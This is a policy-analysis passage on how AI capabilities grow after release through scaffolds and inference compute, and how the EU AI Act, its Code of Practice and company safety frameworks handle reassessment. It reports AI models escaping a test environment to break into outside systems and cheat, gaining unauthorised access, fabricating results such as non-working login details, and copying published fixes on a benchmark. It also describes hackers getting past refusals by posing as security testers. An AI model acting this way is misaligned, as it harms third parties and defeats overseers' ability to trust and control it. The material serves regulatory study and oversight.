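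End dates have worked better when the DEA has banned a single drug. In September 2002 it temporarily banned TFMPP, a stimulant that people took as a substitute for ecstasy. Health officials evaluated it and did not recommend a permanent ban, and the DEA lifted the ban in March 2004. The DEA could not simply renew the order. To keep the ban, it needed a scientific finding within three years at most, which was enough time to evaluate one drug. The agency still uses this power, and in August 2026 it banned three opioid-like substances by name until August 2028 (DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances*, 2026).

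Health officials could also evaluate individual members of the fentanyl class. In October 2024 they recommended permanent bans on seven of them. Nobody commented on the proposed bans, and the DEA completed them in September 2025, two months after Congress had permanently banned the whole class (DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances*, 2025). An end date is therefore more likely to produce learning if whoever wants renewal must supply evidence and somebody can gather it in the time allowed.

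For AI, the effect of an end date would depend largely on what it applied to. If developers' legal duty to test their models for dangerous abilities ended after five years, supporters of testing would have to win a new vote against companies that would save money by letting the duty lapse. Fentanyl traffickers had no lobbyists in Congress to oppose renewing the ban. If the date applied to a government testing programme, the government would lose the staff and records it needed to judge whether testing was still worthwhile. If it applied to the permission to sell a model, the developer would have to submit evidence of how people had used the model to renew that permission, as users of chromium trioxide must under REACH. Requiring renewal would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

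## How much capability AI models gain after release

Regulators who use a threshold, an end date or a small first group of users all start from what testers learned about a model before release. Those tests are a poor guide if users can later get the same model to do much more. Researchers have measured some of this gain, mostly on harmless tasks such as repairing software and answering exam questions.

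### Three ways to get more from the same model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide the gains into three kinds. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, and the others work at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

"Inference gain" comes from using more computing power when the model runs, either on one long attempt or on many attempts at the same problem. A new method of this kind let Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, do about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. "Systems gain" comes from additions to the model, such as tools, prompts, scaffolds or extra training for one narrow job. Google's Big Sleep gives a language model a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 it became the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. "Asset gain" comes from resources the developer and its testers lacked, such as classified data, specialist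 equipment or a government's expertise.

The first two kinds of gain are cheap compared with training a model. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, but building a scaffold takes skill and enough computing power to test it, and Goemans and colleagues cite teams with few resources that have done it. Once someone has built a good scaffold, others can copy it for free, much as OxyContin users learned from each other how to crush the tablets. Asset gains spread less easily because few organisations hold the assets. Goemans and colleagues say that secrecy also makes these gains very hard to estimate.

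One objection is that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can achieve, and Big Sleep and other well-known examples did use models at or near the frontier. One reply is that cheap methods let more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even if they do not raise the highest level anyone can reach. This matters most when a company withholds a strong model, because people may get similar results by running a weaker open-weight model for longer.

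In 2023, Davidson and colleagues tried to measure such gains by asking how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Goemans and colleagues quote one of their results, that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training computation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives a range of five to twenty times for elicitation techniques but names no source. The 2023 estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024, which benefit far more from extra inference computation than earlier models did. Regulators also can't work out from a multiple of training computation which new tasks a model can do.

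### Better scaffolds

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracked progress on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair faults in real open-source software. It compared the strongest model over time in a simple scaffold, which lets the model take an action, look at the result and repeat, with the strongest model in the best scaffold built outside AISI. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. A new model in the simple scaffold usually did worse than the best system built on the previous generation of models.

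The two lines then began to converge. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, scores were getting too close to the test's maximum, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the newest models.

Several measurements from 2026 suggest that the choice of scaffold now matters less, at least for software repair. METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, had been criticised for testing models in its own plain scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat the plain scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat it in 14.5%.

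In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in three scaffolds (also called harnesses). Unlike most earlier comparisons, theirs included a control in which they reran the same model in the same scaffold. On the 45 hardest software tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the test with nothing changed. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were within five percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 93% and 95% of the tasks it completed in all three.

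The scaffold did affect some weaker models' scores, but in opposite directions. An open-source scaffold called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with one model, and 14 points above one of them with another. Liu and Han also cite a study that ran one fixed model through 35 successive versions of the same scaffold. The later versions used nearly twice as much computing and did not score significantly better.

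Gains after release are smaller partly because developers now tune a scaffold to their own model before releasing it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, finds that developers' own scaffolds score two to four points above the best open ones for Claude and Gemini models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a larger gap for xAI's Grok 4, which scored 14 to 16 points higher in xAI's own scaffold than in a public one. Such gains already exist on the day of release, so the developer can measure them then, but an outside tester who uses only a public scaffold will miss them.

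Software repair may be a misleading guide to other work, since the task is narrow and the way to do it is fairly fixed. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues ran ten open-weight models in a simple scaffold and in a more complex one, OpenCode. On repair tasks, OpenCode mainly helped the weaker models. On open-ended tasks, such as writing a whole program from scratch, only the stronger models could make good use of it. Hu and colleagues then built their own scaffold from separate parts and tested each part on the program-writing task. Well-designed tools and specialised helper agents raised scores, while summarising earlier work to save space sometimes lowered them. The combined scaffold raised the scores of two strong models by 7.4 and 6.2 points. But changing the scaffold does not help strong models on every open-ended task. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three leading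 models attempted 36 AI research tasks in three scaffolds, and each model's best of three attempts scored almost the same in all of them.

The largest recent gap is 28 points, reported in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026). GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The paper tested five models on 139 of these questions, three times each, in three scaffolds. The first was the simple loop. The second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater who checked progress, with the same model filling all three roles. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% in the second scaffold.

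That figure leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. When Starace counted those runs as wrong answers, the gap was 14 points. Counting them as wrong penalizes the scaffolds for a fault they didn't cause, but leaving them out may overstate the scaffolds' advantage if the fault occurred more often on difficult questions. The simple loop also had a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor, so some of the gap may come from the tools. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode switched off, which is not how people use leading models on hard problems.

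Before running the tests, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for the weakest model and 3 for the strongest. But on the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, from the weakest model to the strongest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points. Testers therefore cannot assume that a strong model will do equally well in any scaffold, even though many do on software repair.

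These studies compare a few general-purpose scaffolds and report averages, but someone looking for a hazardous use needs only one scaffold that works for one task. Even many findings of small gains would not rule out such a scaffold.

### Scaffolds written by other models

People no longer have to write the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), stronger models built scaffolds for weaker ones. The test used four sets of questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. Each builder model saw 5% of the questions with their answers, wrote a scaffold for a weaker model, checked how well it worked and revised it, usually about five times. Qian and colleagues then ran the finished scaffold on the full set without further help from the builder.

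The weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, answered 49% of the questions correctly without a scaffold. Across 57 scaffolded runs it averaged 76%, with every run beating the starting score and the best reaching 91%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a scaffold, so a good scaffold improved the score more than switching to a stronger model did. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 76% to 87% on average.

Much of the improvement came from moving work out of the model. The builders wrote ordinary code to solve questions that followed a fixed pattern, sorted questions by type and forced answers into the right format. The questions in one of the four sets were so regular that some scaffolds solved them with rules. Such a set is a much easier target than a dangerous real-world task, where nobody supplies labelled examples. The result is still awkward for regulators, because each new model can write scaffolds for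 the models already in circulation, so an open-weight model can become more capable years after its developer stopped working on it.

### More computing power

AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied inference compute directly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five tests, all in the same simple scaffold. They measured compute in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and set token limits well above the usual ones. A model could submit an answer, think again and submit another. When it ran out of room for its earlier work, the scaffold replaced the oldest part with a summary. Each model tried each task ten times, and in half of these attempts the scaffold told it whether its answer was right.

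| Test | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks on a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
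| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. The gains on the two software tests are small partly because they are measured from the large budgets testers already allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarizes the same line of work, reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks, but it measures from 1 million tokens, near the low end of what testers use. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual limit, even though that limit is small.

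Extra attempts helped on all five tests. Models' best answers scored 6 points higher than their first answers on FrontierMath and 17 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam. On that exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback on whether an answer was right and 9 without it. Users seldom have someone to tell them whether an answer is right, but programmers and attackers can run code to see whether it works. AISI found the strongest gains in computing and mathematics, where a system can check its own work.

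Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A budget that was more than enough for one generation of models may therefore be too small for the next.

### Evidence on hazardous tasks

None of the results so far measures how dangerous a model is. A model that has improved at answering questions about files and web pages may not have improved at helping someone cause serious harm. The best evidence on hazardous tasks concerns attacks on computer systems, which testers can try safely in simulations.

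AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), based on work with Irregular, which runs its own cyber tests, found that until late 2025 a bigger token budget had rarely helped models, because they lost track of long tasks and failed to recover from mistakes. Models released from November 2025 onwards could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million let them solve roughly another 8% of AISI's tasks. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

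AISI also expresses the gain as task length, estimating how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, but the increase is clear. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on this simulation and on another involving industrial equipment, and their performance was still improving at the largest budgets.

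These gains take little money and no ingenuity. Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for unusual bursts of computing, but doubt that misuse would stand out. A $10 run certainly would not stand out. Token prices have also been falling, so people can afford more of this computing each year even if the model doesn't change. Attackers may also get systems gain, as a state-sponsored group did in autumn 2025 by building a scaffold around Claude Code.

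The evidence is much thinner for biology and chemistry. AISI's trends report says that search and specialist software brought considerable progress on some steps of biological design, but the systems it tested still could not carry out the whole task. If gains depend on quick, reliable feedback, they may be smaller where checking an answer requires a laboratory experiment. That is an inference from the software and medical tests, and it is too weak a basis for setting a threshold for biological risk.

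### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Testers usually report one score at one token budget. McFadyen and colleagues instead plot a curve showing the share of attempts that had succeeded by each token count. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the reported score is lower than what the model could achieve with more tokens.

They check this by comparing the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

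slope = (score at limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The slope is the number of percentage points a model would gain from ten times the token budget if the curve kept rising at the same rate. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 62% with 50 million (invented figures). The slope is 2 ÷ 0.30, or about 6.6 points, where 0.30 is the base-10 logarithm of 2, because the budget doubled. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope under 1 point as a sign that the curve has nearly flattened. By this measure, all ten models tested on AISI's set of short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

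A flat curve does not establish a model's upper limit either, because the model might do better with a different scaffold, and McFadyen and colleagues used only one. A poor connection between a scaffold and a test can also make a model seem less capable than it is. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19% when minimally connected to the test and 73% when fully connected. Some tests are too easy to show the upper limit. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026, completed nearly all of its longest short-form cyber tasks, so it could not tell how much harder a task they could manage.

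A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are real. When Liu and Han first let models use the internet, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair in 71% of attempts instead of working it out. Those scores overstated the models' ability, so Liu and Han discarded them and cut off internet access. Even on a genuine test, a high score is a lower bound only for that kind of task, and it is weak evidence of how much harm would follow outside the laboratory.

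Published research is a weak basis for deciding what AI cannot do. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used an index of general ability to compare the language models tested in 18,574 papers with the best model available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The true gap may be smaller, because they had to estimate most test dates. Among the papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.5 points. Only about a fifth of the full papers on reasoning models mentioned whether the reasoning mode was on.

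Testers can narrow the gap between a model's score and its real ability in several ways. AISI's protocol tells staff to start with a pilot study, look for obvious failures and fix them, give the model suitable tools, and try a range of prompts and scaffolds. Staff must also report techniques that did not work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI now runs leading models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which a model doesn't complete harder tasks. A reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each, which makes long runs expensive, so AISI also wants to predict their results from cheaper runs.

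Goemans and colleagues say that developers increasingly ask what a person with given skills, money and time could get a model to do, rather than the most the model can do. The answer changes as computing gets cheaper and scaffolds spread, so they also want developers to keep testing after release and to watch public leaderboards, code-sharing sites and online forums for new methods. Investigators similarly searched internet posts for ways to defeat the new OxyContin tablet.

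Developers can cover the remaining uncertainty with a safety margin, as EU rules expect, but these measurements do not support a single standard size. A larger budget added 0.3 points on a medical test, but it made the cyber attack tasks that models could handle about seven times longer. A margin for cyber attacks would therefore have to be far wider than one for medical advice, and it would need to state the budget and scaffold that the testers used. Goemans and colleagues think developers can forecast inference gains fairly well, because performance often follows a regular curve as computing increases. They expect less success in forecasting gains from scaffolds, and little in forecasting gains from assets that the developer has never seen.

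## The EU AI Act: thresholds before release and reviews after it

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires some developers to plan for gains in their models' abilities after release. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. All developers of these models must meet documentation and copyright requirements. Developers of the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are dangers that arise from those models' abilities and could cause widespread harm, for example to public health or security.

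### A threshold for training and thresholds for ability

The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and nobody has to agree on how to measure danger. Like tonnage under REACH, the number is easy to measure but only loosely related to risk.

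Computation after release does not count towards this threshold, and it would add very little if it did. Suppose a model needs a trillion operations to produce one token (an invented figure). An attempted cyber attack that uses 50 million tokens would then take 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1/200,000 of the threshold. Yet in AISI's tests, a budget of that size let leading models handle much longer attack tasks. Adding up all users' computation would not help, because the total would mostly reflect the model's popularity. A better scaffold might not add any computation.

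The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk group itself, based partly on what the model can do, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. But someone first has to notice that the model has become more capable.

Thresholds based on ability come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 people and organisations took part. The Code is voluntary, and developers who sign it can use it as evidence, though not conclusive proof, that they comply with the Act. Developers who do not sign have to show compliance in another way.

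The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each danger they set measurable capability thresholds, called systemic risk tiers. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. Developers also describe the safeguards they would need at each tier, and estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier their models have reached.

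Developers choose these tiers themselves, and many companies have set vague ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. Eight scored 10% or less for setting numerical thresholds. Most of the 12 policies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help to an attacker would count as meaningful. Meta's framework was more concrete. One outcome it aims to prevent is a model breaking into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help, which testers could check for in a simulation.

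### What developers must do after release

Before release, developers who follow the Code carry out a full risk assessment. Their testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it, and must adjust inference compute, scaffolds and tools accordingly. They must also try scaffolds like those people already use with similar models. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. This standard is demanding, but it covers only methods known before release.

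Four of the Code's provisions deal with later gains.

| Provision | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Light tests (Measure 1.2) | At trigger points the developer chooses, such as a date, wider user access or more inference compute | Runs quick tests, and does more thorough ones if the results call for it |
| Post-market monitoring (Measure 3.5) | As long as the model is on the market | Collects evidence about what the model can do and how people use it |
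| Safety margin (Measure 4.1) | Whenever the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable | Allows for missed abilities, later gains and failed safeguards |
| Model Report updates (Measure 7.6) | When the case for the model weakens, and every six months for the most capable models | Reassesses the risks and sends the AI Office a new report |

The trigger points for light tests address gains from scaffolds and computing power. A developer could, for example, retest a model when raising users' token limit. But light tests do not have to meet the Code's standard for elicitation, so a quick test in an old scaffold might show no change even if users with a better scaffold were getting far more out of the model.

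Post-market monitoring could catch what these tests miss. The Code's examples include user feedback, rewards for reporting faults, public leaderboards, and searches of code-sharing sites, known malware and online forums. Developers must consider these methods but need not use them all. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also analyse what people ask it to do. It loses this information if it publishes the model's parameters, because people can then run the model on their own computers. Under the Code, monitoring ends when the developer stops offering the model, but downloaded copies stay in use.

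Developers must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers choose the evaluators using criteria they publish, but they normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days. This gives outsiders a chance to find new abilities before someone uses them to cause harm.

The safety margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, for abilities that testers failed to elicit, and for people getting round the safeguards. Developers must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. The Code does not specify the margin's size or how to calculate it, which is reasonable because gains vary so much between tasks. But developers may describe risks in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which makes it hard to tell how far a model is from a threshold.

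The Model Report is more useful here because developers must explain their safety margins in it and list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for the model would no longer hold. For example, a developer could write that it had tested the model with up to 50 million tokens in two scaffolds, and that its case would fail if a new scaffold solved a particular set of tasks. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could then check whether that had happened, though it could check little if the conditions were vague.

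### When a developer must reassess a model

Developers must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model has materially weakened. The Code's examples include new tools, more inference compute, new uses, better testing methods, and a serious incident involving the same model or a similar one. (Developers must also report serious incidents separately, within set deadlines.)

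A developer that plans a change itself, such as giving the model new tools, must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If the gain in capability comes from users, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for an update. The Code does not define that period, and a developer that monitors its models poorly may never learn of those grounds.

The six-monthly update covers only a developer's most capable models on the market. The developer can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to resources have not changed, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than a suitable reference model.

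The first exception should not apply when users have found a better scaffold, because the Code treats access to tools and computing power as something that can change. The limit to the most capable models is a bigger problem. Once a developer releases a stronger model, its older ones may no longer qualify for regular updates, even though people can still use them and newer models can write better scaffolds for them. The exception for models no riskier than a reference model also has a weakness, because the reference can be a model that went on sale before the Code existed and never had a full assessment under it. But developers cannot use such a model as the reference if they have other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

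If a developer finds the risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Code suggests that developers could first give access only to selected users, then widen it as monitoring results come in, an approach close to adaptive licensing.

### Precaution without approval

The Code invokes the precautionary principle by name, especially for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess for lack of good data. Under the Code, developers should therefore project current trends in adoption and research forward when they identify risks. This goes a little further than the Commission's 2000 communication, which applied only to dangers that scientists had already identified.

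Like strong precaution, the Code also puts the burden of justification on the maker, who must explain in writing why a model's risks are acceptable. But nobody has to approve the explanation before release. A drug company has to wait for the FDA's decision, whereas an AI developer decides for itself and gives the AI Office its report by the day of release. It can send the full report up to 15 working days later if it has supplied an interim version and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith.

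This makes the quality of the developer's own rules important. It also lets a developer release a model quickly and keeps the AI Office from facing the queue of applications that overwhelmed the Commission under REACH.

### What companies had promised in their own frameworks

The Code requires developers to have a safety framework and to review it at least once a year. Most leading companies already had one, because they had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

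The frameworks differ in what they say about testing models again.

| Company | Commitment in the version assessed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing; takes account of widely available improvements made after training |
| Naver | Tests every three months, or when performance increases sixfold |
| Microsoft | Tests at least every six months for gains from extra training and tools |
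| G42 | Reports test results to its leadership at least every six months |
| Google DeepMind | May update its safety case and safeguards if it judges that monitoring makes this necessary |
| Meta | Holds regular exercises to identify new threats, without saying how often |

Once a model is on sale, testing it at fixed intervals is more useful than testing triggered by training, because users can improve their scaffolds (the software they build around the model) while its parameters stay the same. Anthropic, Naver and Microsoft committed to testing at intervals. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for how often they would test, and seven scored 10% or less for considering improvements made after training.

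The scores were worse for risks that nobody had listed in advance. Nine companies scored 10% or less for having a process to find new kinds of risk after release, and ten scored that low for adding such risks to their assessments. Meta did best, with 50% and 75%, because it committed to designing new tests when its experts identified a new threat. But it would do so only if a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, so an ability that helped with one important step might not count. xAI said it might learn about risks by observing how people used its models, but apparently only risks of the kinds it had already listed.

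These scores measure what companies put in writing, and a company may do more or less in practice. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Scoring requires judgement, although several researchers checked each score and SaferAI published its reasons. Some scores are also out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

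Companies may have a reason to keep their promises vague. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to test "as appropriate" than a promise to test every three months. The Code helps by setting some minimum requirements, such as the six-monthly update, that apply however a company words its own policy.

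### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply with the Act since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, and can now demand documents, test models and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that went on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Older models therefore get the most time, although users have had the longest to build scaffolds for them.

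The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks. The requests went to more than thirty companies, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). That is about one company for each member of the evaluation unit, and a company may offer several models that change during the year.

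The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other developers' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. These channels may be its best chance of learning about a capability gain that a developer has missed or kept quiet about.

Two incidents in the summer tested the rules early. OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office judged the documents that the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient and asked them for information about security, outside evaluation and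 how they monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

The Commission has also threatened to go further. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Withdrawal could work well against a model that runs on a company's servers. But nobody yet knows how long a contested withdrawal would take, and the Makena case suggests that a company has little reason to hurry while its product is still on sale.

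### Does the Act assume predictable change?

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, doubts that the Act can cope with surprises. In *Adaptive Regulation* (2026), he asked 14 questions about each of eight EU digital laws passed between 2022 and 2024. The questions cover four stages: noticing what happens, deciding when to review a rule, changing it, and learning from the change.

| Stage | What Schrepel looked for | What he found in the AI Act |
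|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Duties to collect data, live data feeds, and reports that computers can process | Some annual reports, but no live feeds or duty to report in a machine-readable form |
| Deciding | Defined indicators, fixed review dates and mandatory reviews | Indicators that include technological breakthroughs; reviews every year for some parts and every four years for others |
| Changing | Which parts officials can change, how, and in which direction | The Commission can change annexes and procedures; core definitions need new legislation |
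| Learning | Expert bodies, who can start a revision, consultation, and impact assessments | Three bodies that feed experience back, but only the Commission can propose a revision |

The AI Act does better than most of the eight laws. Schrepel particularly praises its expert bodies and defined indicators. But he argues that its procedures suit "a world where AI evolves predictably and incrementally", because they depend on scheduled reviews, delayed reports and one institution that decides when to act. The yearly reviews cover only the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses, not the rules for general-purpose models.

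The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by purpose, such as healthcare or education, and set stricter rules for riskier purposes. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, sorting by purpose no longer made sense, because people could use one model for almost any purpose. The European Parliament added the rules for general-purpose models, including the compute threshold. This was fairly easy because the Act had not yet become law. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, the EU would have had to amend a finished law.

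Schrepel proposes that regulators receive data continuously and that some reviews start automatically when an indicator passes a set level. He would also add emergency reviews and let a group of member states representing at least 35% of the EU's population request a review. He accepts that constant changes to the rules would make it hard for companies to plan, and that regulators cannot count the useful products a rule prevented.

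Schrepel's method measures what is written in the laws, so a law can do well by promising a review that never changes anything. McCray and colleagues found many such promises in American regulation. Schrepel also does not test whether laws that meet more of his criteria work better in practice.

He also mentions codes of practice only as an example of consultation, but the Code addresses part of his criticism. Under the Code, a new tool, a larger token budget or an incident with a similar model can require a new assessment at any time, and the safety margin is meant to cover gains that nobody has predicted in detail. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, and it can propose updates without sending the whole Act back to legislators.

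The Code does less to meet his demands for independent triggers and better data. Developers usually decide whether their own case has weakened, they report in ordinary documents, and the AI Office sees their logs only if it asks. A measurable trigger, such as a set rise in a model's score on a public test of cyber-attack ability, would leave less to the developer's judgement, but users could still find abilities the test did not cover.

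The Code also cannot fix the Act if the Act's categories stop making sense, as those in the 2021 draft did. Schrepel's argument is therefore strongest for changes in the kind of technology the EU has to regulate. It is weaker for a known model that becomes more capable through scaffolds or computing power, because the Code anticipates such gains. Whether the Code works will depend largely on how quickly developers notice them and whether the AI Office can tell when developers have not.

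## Claude Code and Grok: two misuses of released AI systems

A duty to reassess a model helps only if somebody notices that people are using it in a new and harmful way. In autumn 2025 Anthropic caught a group of hackers using its coding product, Claude Code, for espionage. A few months later, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised pictures of real people. Anyone on X could see those pictures, but only Anthropic could see what the hackers were asking its model to do.

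### Espionage with Claude Code

Claude Code lets Anthropic's model, Claude, read files, run commands and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that depended on Claude Code. Most of what outsiders know about the operation comes from the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

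The group had built a scaffold around Claude Code so several copies of the model could work at once. People in the group chose the targets and approved the most serious steps. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Most of the scaffold's tools were ordinary security software that anyone can download, and the group mainly added the software that connected them to the model.

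Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks. The hackers got past this by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences. Real firms do this work, so a single request often looked legitimate. Anthropic says it eventually noticed the attack because it was so sustained. At its busiest, the model was carrying out several operations a second.

Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and shared its findings with the authorities. It counted about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed that the group had broken into a few of them. It published its account in November, two months after it first noticed the attack. By then it had improved the automated filters that look for cyber misuse and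 was working on ways to detect such attacks earlier.

Anthropic does not say when the operation began, so outsiders cannot work out exactly how long the company took to notice it. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyber attacks, dates the campaign to September 2025, which suggests a delay of days or weeks.

Outsiders can check little of the rest of the account. Anthropic did not publish its evidence that the group worked for the Chinese state, or any technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. MITRE more cautiously describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". Only Anthropic has the logs behind the figure of 80 to 90%, which also serves as advertising for the model it sells.

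But the company also admitted that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, for example by claiming to have login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. The account of the break-ins is easier to trust than the percentages, because the victims and the authorities could have contradicted it.

### What a provider cannot see

Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only how people use Claude, so it cannot check its view that attackers probably use other leading models in the same way. Banning the accounts cut the group off from Claude, but the group still had its scaffold and could try connecting it to another company's model. If the group ran an open-weight model itself, no provider would see the requests.

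This group was also fairly easy to notice because it attacked about 30 organisations and kept going. Someone who makes a few cheap attempts against one company, like those in AISI's cyber tests, may send no more requests than a busy programmer. Providers could refuse all requests that look like hacking, but that would also turn away people who defend networks. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the data in this case.

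Regulators cannot tell how many cases of misuse a provider misses from the cases it catches, just as the FDA could not calculate a rate of harm from voluntary reports. An index of security research lists 37 numbered groups under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. That number may reflect more misuse, better detection or both.

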